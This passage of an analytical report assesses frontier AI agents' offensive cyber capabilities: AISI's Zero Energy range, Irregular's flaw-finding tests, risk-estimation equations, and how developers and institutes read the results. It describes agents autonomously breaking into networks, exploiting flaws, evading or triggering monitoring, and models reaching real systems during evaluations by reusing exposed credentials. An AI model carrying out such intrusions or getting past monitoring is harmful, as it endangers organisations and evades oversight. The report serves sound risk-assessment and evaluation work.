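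There is little sign that the agents had become better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short evasion challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. In the same set, the average for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. The set has only 22 challenges across three areas, so a real change in evasion could have been missed, but the improvement that helped on Zero Energy may not extend to avoiding detection.

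AISI also had to turn off Windows protections that keep sensitive information, including some login credentials, in an isolated part of a computer's memory. The protections didn't work well on Zero Energy because its simulated machines run inside other simulated machines. How much turning them off helped an agent depends on whether its route involved taking credentials from memory, which the protections make harder.

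The machines also had only the security updates released before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A fully updated network would have been harder to attack. But many companies install updates late, so a gap of a few months may be realistic.

Because of a router error, the agents could reach some of the protected systems directly. AISI had intended them to start outside and take over an outward-facing machine first. The agents still had no login details, and AISI treats the test as one in which an attacker already has a foothold.

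This error affects how to read "no planted route". Nobody put it there for the agents to find, and real networks contain accidental errors too. But it removed much of the work of breaking in, and it was present in every run, so the 12 successes don't show how often the agent would have got in without it. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one test starting outside the network and the other from an existing foothold.

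Other features of the test could have made the agents look less capable. AISI blocked internet access, so the agents couldn't look anything up or download tools. The company had no real employees to deceive, no cloud services, and none of the forgotten old systems that often give intruders a way in. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve performance, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, but not of their success rate against real companies, which could be lower if they have good defenders.

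The results answer several objections to earlier ranges. The agents succeeded without a route designed for them or a list of known techniques to follow, and 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a single lucky attempt. The results only partly answer the objection that ranges are poorly defended, because Zero Energy had real protections but lacked some that a well-run company would have. The test doesn't show how the agents would perform against human defenders, when starting from outside the network, on a large network with cloud systems, or on any other network.

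### Evidence from real systems

Testing agents on systems that weren't built as tests can narrow some of these gaps. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes testing several models on a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs in a commercial cloud. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but it had the same defences and monitoring. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.

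One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step chain that let an ordinary user access other people's data and running programs. AISI's engineers hadn't known about the problem and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The chain is short compared with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but it ran through a cloud system built for daily work, so it is good evidence that the skills carry over to at least one environment that Zero Energy lacks.

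In the exercise, a basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An organisation with only the basic system could have missed the attack entirely, and the advanced system's warning would have helped only if somebody acted on it. The exercise covered one organisation and gives no success rate, so it can't show how often such attacks would be detected or missed.

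Irregular tested single products instead of whole networks. On its suite of challenges with no planted flaws, called FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra's 86 successes out of 226 compare with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
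| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's results were almost the same at the first three levels. The predictions are therefore at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Both models scored zero at the top level, which probably reflects a real limit, but it is hard to judge from those scores how much more skill a model would need.

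GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws. One let an attacker who could reach a server running a widely used database run commands on it. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products. A third flaw, in a common browser, wouldn't have been enough on its own to take over the browser in its normal configuration.

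These results show that agents can find flaws that evaluators didn't plant, but not that an agent could combine such flaws into an attack on a company. The long scenarios do test whole attacks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on them, well below its perfect record on Zero Energy, so an assessor who had seen only Zero Energy would have overestimated how reliably the model completes long attacks.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but AISI judges that the Astra models carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, which supports OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical". The two findings are compatible if Irregular means products with all their protections on. Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices, but it had some protections off and an accidental opening in its router. An attacker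 can also compromise a network through the way its parts connect, even if each product is secure. Anyone who quotes either finding should state which protections were on.

Most attackers don't need to break into a well-defended system. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that agents can get into some real systems, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many systems the agents tried and failed to enter.

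As of September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software patches. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

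Zero Energy may therefore be harder to attack than the real network of a poorly protected organisation. An agent far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra could still be useful against a company that reuses passwords, and its failure on a hardened range would be weak evidence that such a company is safe. Zero Energy was easier to attack than the network of a company with good defences and an alert security team.

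### When a passing score isn't a finished job

Tests of ordinary work have a similar weakness, because an automatic check covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write into it, and a client or colleague usually has others.

In its 2025 research update *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' own developers on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to merge into the project without changes. Typical problems included missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain.

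With only 18 tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, but the gap between 38% and zero is still too large to attribute to chance. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish the code that passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The agent could therefore deliver less alone than its test score suggested, but it could still help someone willing to finish the job, which the merge rate doesn't capture.

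Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. The reason for the gap still matters, because METR's time horizons are also based mainly on automatic grading. If an agent has a 50% horizon of a working week, less than half of its work on tasks of that length may be usable by an employer without changes.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies a client's standard directly. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

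GPT-6 Astra did far worse on these projects than on Zero Energy. It also did worse than its time horizon of about a working week might suggest, since half of the projects took professionals less than 12 hours. Some of the gap arises because many of the projects involve design, video or three-dimensional models, and agents have had much shorter time horizons on visual tasks than on programming. Some of it comes from the stricter standard, but the overall percentages don't show how much each factor contributes.

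The standard may also be stricter than some clients need. A client might accept slightly worse work if it cost a tenth as much, but the index would count that project as a failure.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

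The models averaged 82% but completed no task to standard, an extreme case of the gap between partial credit and completion. Their work may have been close on every task and needed only a little editing, or they may have done the routine parts well and missed the part that mattered. Epoch's description of the research tasks suggests the second explanation. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Epoch's staff were also judging work they know unusually well, and some of their expectations may have been hard for any newcomer to guess. Two Claude models reached the lower standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data center.

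Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This would make it hard for an agent to improve a report by checking it repeatedly, because it may stop too early. An agent on Zero Energy doesn't depend on its own judgement in the same way, because it can test whether a password works and keep trying until one does.

Agents' success at hacking may therefore not shrink as much outside the laboratory as their success at office work does. An intruder's code doesn't have to pass review, and a clumsy attack that reaches the data does as much damage as an elegant one. On a monitored network, however, the attack must go unnoticed or finish before the defenders can react. An attack that works but sets off every alarm is like code that passes its tests but can't be merged, and Zero Energy had no defenders to stop such an attack.

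## How success rates become risk estimates

Besides an agent's success rate, analysts have to estimate how many people will use it for attacks and how much each attack will cost the victim. They would need these estimates even if evaluators knew exactly how often the agent succeeds against real companies, and the estimates are often much less certain than the success rate.

### The risk equation

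Most quantitative models of cyber risk use some form of this equation:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The risk from AI is the change in this figure, so analysts calculate it once with AI, once without, and subtract.

In a hypothetical example, 20 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of harm per success, for a total of $50 million. If an agent doubles their success rate and changes nothing else, it adds $50 million. If it also lets each gang attack 80 companies and attracts ten new gangs, the total rises to $240 million, an increase of $190 million. A cyber range could at best measure the doubled success rate. The same agent might add nothing if the gangs already do as well with ordinary tools, or if safeguards keep them from using it.

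### Which stages of an attack AI makes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could make the expensive stages of an attack far cheaper, which would bring advanced attacks within reach of less skilled and less wealthy groups. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack to study. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's resources.

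Ten security experts at Google checked the bottlenecks by estimating what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. Weaponization, which includes writing malware, made up the largest share of the cost, at 36% on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%.

These shares limit how much AI can save attackers by helping with one stage. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in attackers' costs. With the average shares from the Google survey, AI would have to make the five most expensive of the seven stages free to reach that threshold.

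The experts assumed an attacker with the skills of a typical Google security specialist, though. For a gang that can't write malware at all, AI that writes it makes a new attack possible, which a cost share doesn't capture. The averages also come from few cases. The average for the last stage, in which intruders steal data or do damage, was $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

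### From benchmark scores to dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates every term in the equation for nine kinds of attack. Most of the core team work at SaferAI, a nonprofit. In the paper's most detailed example, ransomware gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the data.

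They first estimated the harm without AI. Starting from about 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks, they estimated how many fit the description and arrived at ten. They put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year, the success rate at 6.4%, and the harm per success at about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, they scaled up the gangs' implied ransom income to cover all such groups and got about $600 million a year. That is fairly close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analytics company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. The check covers attempts, success rates and ransoms, but not recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the estimated harm.

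To account for AI, the team used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts how an AI that could solve everything up to a given task would change each factor, including the chance of success at each step of the attack. The experts gave a best guess with high and low values, discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took the experts so much time that they covered only the ransomware example. For all nine kinds of attack, the team also got estimates from a language model that played five different experts.

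Finally, a computer drew a value for each factor from the experts' distributions, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The table shows the ransomware results from the simulated experts for the best AI of late 2025.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
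| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
| Total annual harm | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely total, $103 million, can't be compared directly with the $102 million estimated without AI to find how much harm AI adds. The $102 million is the product of single best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Expected harm is the mean of that distribution, and the worst 5% of outcomes alone add at least $87 million to it.

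The human experts expected AI to increase the total much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. For two of the nine kinds of attack, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which often gave narrower ranges than the team had used for the figures without AI. Narrower ranges can cut off a long upper tail, which lowers the mean, so the apparent reduction may not be real.

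Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because they are based on an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, and the best models have since solved nearly all of it.

### Putting a cyber-range result into the equation

Analysts need to know how much cybercrime there is already to judge whether an increase is large. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) makes this point and estimates current damages at about $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides that total among ten kinds of attack and estimates the extra harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

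For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and $4 million of harm per success. For the success rate of the extra attempts, they use the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 6 completions in 10 runs on The Last Ones:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten kinds of attack, the total comes to $67.9 billion.

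The 95% interval for the success rate in those ten runs is 31% to 83%, which alone would put the $12 billion estimate between $6 billion and $17 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying step probabilities, which gives 8.4%. They treat this and the rate from the ten runs as estimates of the same quantity, and call the sevenfold gap between them an open question.

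Much of the gap arises because at least four of the seven step probabilities, which come from the ransomware example by Murray and colleagues, match the values for gangs without AI. With the most likely values for gangs with AI, the chance of completing the same steps is about 15%, or 22% without the initial break-in, which The Last Ones skips. The remaining gap may exist because Mythos Preview is more capable than the AI of late 2025, and because a company's defenders would stop some attacks that succeed on the range.

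The choice between 8.4% and 60% has a small effect on the total, which would fall only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Nearly $50 billion comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, for which the model doesn't use the range result. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for those crimes themselves, as illustrations, so most of the total isn't evidence about what agents can do on long tasks.

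The calculation also leaves out any increase in existing attackers' success rate, which it assumes is 50%. If AI raised that rate to 60%, the rate used for the extra attempts, ransomware attacks on large companies would cause $32 billion of added harm instead of $12 billion.

Another way to deal with uncertainty about capability is to estimate the harm that would follow if AI had a given capability. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the most powerful exploits, self-spreading malware that destroys data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in added damage a year. Evaluators can then test separately whether AI has that effect.

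Harm per success is hardest to estimate for attacks that have never happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Past incidents are of little use for estimating how likely such an attack is.

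### Retries and detection

An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and failing has no consequences.

Suppose instead that each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 30% chance of a detection that ends the campaign, and a 40% chance of a harmless failure that the attacker can retry. If E is the chance of eventual success, then

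E = 0.3 + 0.4E, which gives E = 0.3/0.6 = 50%

More generally, if each attempt has a chance s of success and a chance d of detection, the chance of eventual success is s/(s + d). Allowing more retries barely changes the 50%, because the average campaign ends after fewer than two attempts. The table compares the agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts with a weaker one that succeeds on 3%, when both can retry until they succeed or get caught.

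| Chance of detection per attempt | 30% agent | 3% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 23% |
| 30% | 50% | 9% |

Without detection, the weaker agent always gets in eventually. With a 10% chance of detection, it usually gets caught first, while the stronger agent still succeeds three times out of four. An estimate that ignores detection therefore overstates the risk most for weak agents.

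An attacker detected at one company may still attack others. A gang that attacks 20 companies, with a 50% chance of success at each, can expect to break into ten.

Attempts on the same company may not be independent, because they all face the same defences. An agent might average 30% because it always gets into three companies out of ten and never into the other seven. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen company would have a 30% chance of at least one success, but one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen companies would have a 97% chance. Real targets probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

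Failed attempts can also make later ones easier or harder. Repeated runs on a cyber range capture neither effect, because evaluators reset the network each time.

Analysts also need to check that the success rate and the number they multiply it by use the same unit, such as single attempts or companies. If a gang makes 200 attempts, each on a different company, a 30% success rate per attempt gives 60 break-ins. If it makes ten attempts on each of 20 companies, it can break into at most 20. Multiplying 200 by 97%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, would give 194 because it counts the retries twice.

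### How overstated inputs multiply

Because the equation multiplies its factors, it also multiplies their errors. An analyst might add a fifth factor to the equation's four, such as the share of attackers who get past a model's safeguards. If each of the five estimates is 1.5 times too high, the result is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times too high, even though none of the errors would look serious by itself.

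If each factor is as likely to be 1.5 times too low as 1.5 times too high, the errors partly cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 2.5. The error is larger if every factor is wrong in the same direction, which can easily happen when each high input seems like a sensible precaution.

In the ransomware simulation, the table's 95th percentiles for gangs, attempts, success and recovery cost multiply to about $9.5 billion a year. But the simulation's 95th percentile for recovery costs is $1.38 billion, because all four factors are rarely that high at once. Treating the product as a 95th percentile would overstate it about sevenfold.

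Double counting can make a risk estimate too low or too high. Murray and colleagues don't treat evading the victim's defences as a separate step, because other steps already reflect it. Adding it with, say, a 70% chance of success would have wrongly cut the overall success rate from 6.4% to 4.5%. If AI makes malware 1.5 times as likely to work and an analyst includes this in two steps, the estimate is multiplied by 2.25 instead of 1.5. Kinds of attack can overlap too. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the harm from each kind separately is a simplification, because criminals use stolen passwords in ransomware attacks.

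Estimating an attack's difficulty from the difficulty of benchmark tasks also introduces error. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, but some tasks take a long time only because they are tedious. Some steps of an attack have little in common with any benchmark task. Murray and colleagues linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well an attacker could encrypt files, but those tasks are little guide to how well the attacker could bargain with a victim. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the method, one of the method's developers said that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. The team is adding other evidence, including cyber ranges.

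Analysts can also inflate an estimate by treating a best result as an average. The 60% success rate came from a model with up to 100 million tokens per run, and many attackers would use fewer tokens or a weaker model. Figures for harm can have a similar bias. The recovery cost of $0.65 million in the estimate without AI comes from a survey of companies about their most significant ransomware attack, so the average attack probably costs less.

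### When an upper bound is reasonable

A high estimate can still be the right one to use. If underestimating a risk could lead to a disaster and overestimating it would only delay a product, a cautious decision-maker has good reason to ask how bad the harm could plausibly be.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of adding $5 million of harm a year and a 10% chance of adding $300 million. The table shows whether a safeguard that prevents all this harm looks worth its annual cost.

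| Estimate used | Harm | Safeguard costing $20 million | Safeguard costing $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | $5 million | No | No |
| Mean | $34.5 million | Yes | No |
| 95th percentile | $300 million | Yes | Yes |

The most likely value is a poor guide here because it ignores the 10% chance of a very large loss. The mean includes that chance but treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a steady small loss. The 95th percentile would justify paying $100 million to avoid an average loss of $34.5 million. This might be right if society couldn't recover from the larger loss. But that is a judgement about how cautious to be, and if analysts have already raised the inputs without telling decision-makers, the decision-makers can't make that judgement and might add a second safety margin.

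Upper bounds are most useful for ruling out a problem. If a deliberately high estimate is acceptable, nobody needs a better one. If it is too high, the true risk could still be acceptable, so the next step is to improve the estimate. Upper bounds work badly for comparing risks. A government that compares one team's upper bound for cyberattacks with another team's mean for biological weapons could easily spend its money on the smaller problem.

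An upper bound also has to be at least as high as the true figure. Anterola and colleagues describe their $67.9 billion estimate as an upper bound because it ignores how AI could help defenders. If AI prevented half of the added harm from high-volume crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. But they also say that autonomous agents could launch far more attacks than they assume, and their calculation leaves out any improvement by existing attackers. The true figure could therefore be above or below $67.9 billion.

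A range shows the uncertainty, but a regulator can't decide what to do from one that runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on presenting such estimates usefully, and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. In their simulation, this one kind of ransomware attack has a 5% chance of causing more than $1.75 billion of harm a year. A regulator could decide whether that risk is acceptable without treating $1.75 billion as a forecast.

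## How institutes and developers read the same results

A developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model, while a government institute reports what its tests have shown. The two can therefore describe similar results very differently without disagreeing about the facts.

Developers are sometimes at least as worried as the institutes. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before AISI published its tests of the model, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" three months before AISI published results that supported the rating. The Chinese company DeepSeek's own figures put its model closer to the best US models than CAISI's tests did.

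### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, says the aim was to reduce the risks of broad access. Anthropic's case was mainly about software flaws, and its announcement described a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit them. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system. Glasswing gave the organisations that maintain important software a chance to fix such bugs before attackers had similar models.

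AISI instead tested whether the model could attack a company network. It concluded that, once someone had given the model access to the network, the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

These statements are compatible because taking over a company's network, as in The Last Ones, is a different task from finding flaws in an operating system, and results on one don't measure the other. Anthropic could have good reason to withhold a model that finds dangerous flaws in browsers, even if that model would fail against a guarded network. AISI's "small, weakly defended" doesn't rebut Anthropic, because the words "at least" make it a minimum. But Anthropic's decision isn't evidence that the model can break into well-defended companies.

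In its June review, Epoch AI considered a third question, whether Mythos Preview was a big improvement on earlier models. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so Epoch concluded that Anthropic was right about the half of its claim that concerned exploiting them.

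The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. Comparing the two models on the same code with the same budget would separate the effects of skill and money.

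Epoch also cites curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This result is hard to interpret, because even a much better tool will find little in code that has few flaws left. Overall, Epoch judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

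Users' accounts partly support this. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, credits the model with scanning code much faster and helping experienced staff reduce false positives. Another person in the article says that even with a weaker prompt, it finds more than earlier models did. If so, the model could help unskilled attackers more than benchmark scores suggest, because evaluators usually write good prompts for every model they test. But early users told Axios that people still had to direct the models and check their findings, which limits what an unskilled attacker could do with one.

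### Two versions with the same name

Part of the disagreement arose because Mythos Preview had two checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing participants received the stronger one on 7 April, and that checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in AISI's May results. AISI's April report therefore probably described a weaker model than the one Anthropic was restricting at the time.

Reporters saw the results in the order AISI published them. In mid-May, Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities a month after its launch. If Epoch is right, Glasswing participants had been using the version with those capabilities all along, and the apparent progress came from the order of testing.

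The early version also made Anthropic's decision look odd, because OpenAI had released a model with similar scores. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. In April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Its two figures for that model therefore differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models. Both models scored close to the maximum on several other benchmarks, which were too easy to separate them. The difference between the models became clear only with the stronger checkpoint and harder tests.

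Sceptics also pointed out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the checkpoint that Anthropic withheld was better at exploiting flaws and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating requires

Some developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

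- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition includes a number, so no benchmark score or step count can settle whether a model meets it. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many", which protections make a target "hardened", and how different an attack must be to count as novel. Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in attackers' costs is easier to measure, but evaluators would still have to estimate those costs.

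On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. This is logically close to what AISI had said in April about Mythos Preview and well-defended systems, since in both cases the tests had neither shown the dangerous ability nor ruled it out. AISI's statement sounds reassuring because it reported what the tests had demonstrated, while OpenAI's sounds alarming because the company had to decide whether to continue without stricter security, and its doubt was a reason to act. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for risky actions.

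By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The evidence it published was mostly about the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the benchmark's known flaws might have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the same browser engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

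In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a web page file. It combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack some hardened software, but a browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI's September summary is also looser than the condition, which requires no human intervention at all. The summary describes a model that, given the right tools and access, works "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published, but based on the published examples alone, a reasonable person could think that Astra hadn't quite met the first condition.

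The browser takeover seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular may have left more protections on, or OpenAI's experts may have put more effort into each target. This disagreement is about what the model managed to do, unlike the one over Mythos Preview. Trying OpenAI's browser attack against Irregular's configuration would help resolve it.

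### What AISI and the NCSC said in December

AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating. They are relevant to the second condition. OpenAI's published evidence concerned flaws in individual products, whereas AISI's concerned a whole attack. The case for the rating is now stronger, because a model has to meet only one condition and there is substantial evidence for each. That case still depends on whether a network without human defenders counts as hardened.

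AISI described the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

In the summary of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. A test of two models on one network can't show that every organisation's risk has risen. But the NCSC didn't need to wait for proof, because its advice would be sensible even if the risk had risen only a little.

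A week earlier, the NCSC had sounded much calmer about the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing. According to Martin, the agency said the agents' tools offered nothing that typical attackers didn't already have. The statements are consistent because the November one describes what criminals were doing, often with cheap open models, while the December one concerns the best models with their safeguards off. A reader would need both to understand that such attacks may be coming but weren't yet common.

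### CAISI's eight-month gap

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. In one, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compares CAISI's results directly with the developer's.

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best US models and performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI also calculated that, on DeepSeek's own figures, the model would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Those figures come from the model's technical report and are a separate set of measurements, not a reply to CAISI.

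CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five subject areas:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
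| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Mathematics (average of three) | 98% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The overall rating comes from a statistical model in which each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, the ratings imply a success rate of about 82% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for DeepSeek V4.

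The two-month and eight-month figures differ mainly because of the choice of benchmarks. Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek V4 by 14 to 17 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's report covered none of these. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 ranged from five points behind to five points ahead. Both organisations could therefore report their results accurately and still reach different conclusions.

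CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it still had to choose how to weight them, and it gave the five subject areas equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. If you average the percentages with CAISI's weights, Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 if each benchmark has equal weight. CAISI's statistical model doesn't average percentages, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the size of the gap depends partly on the weighting.

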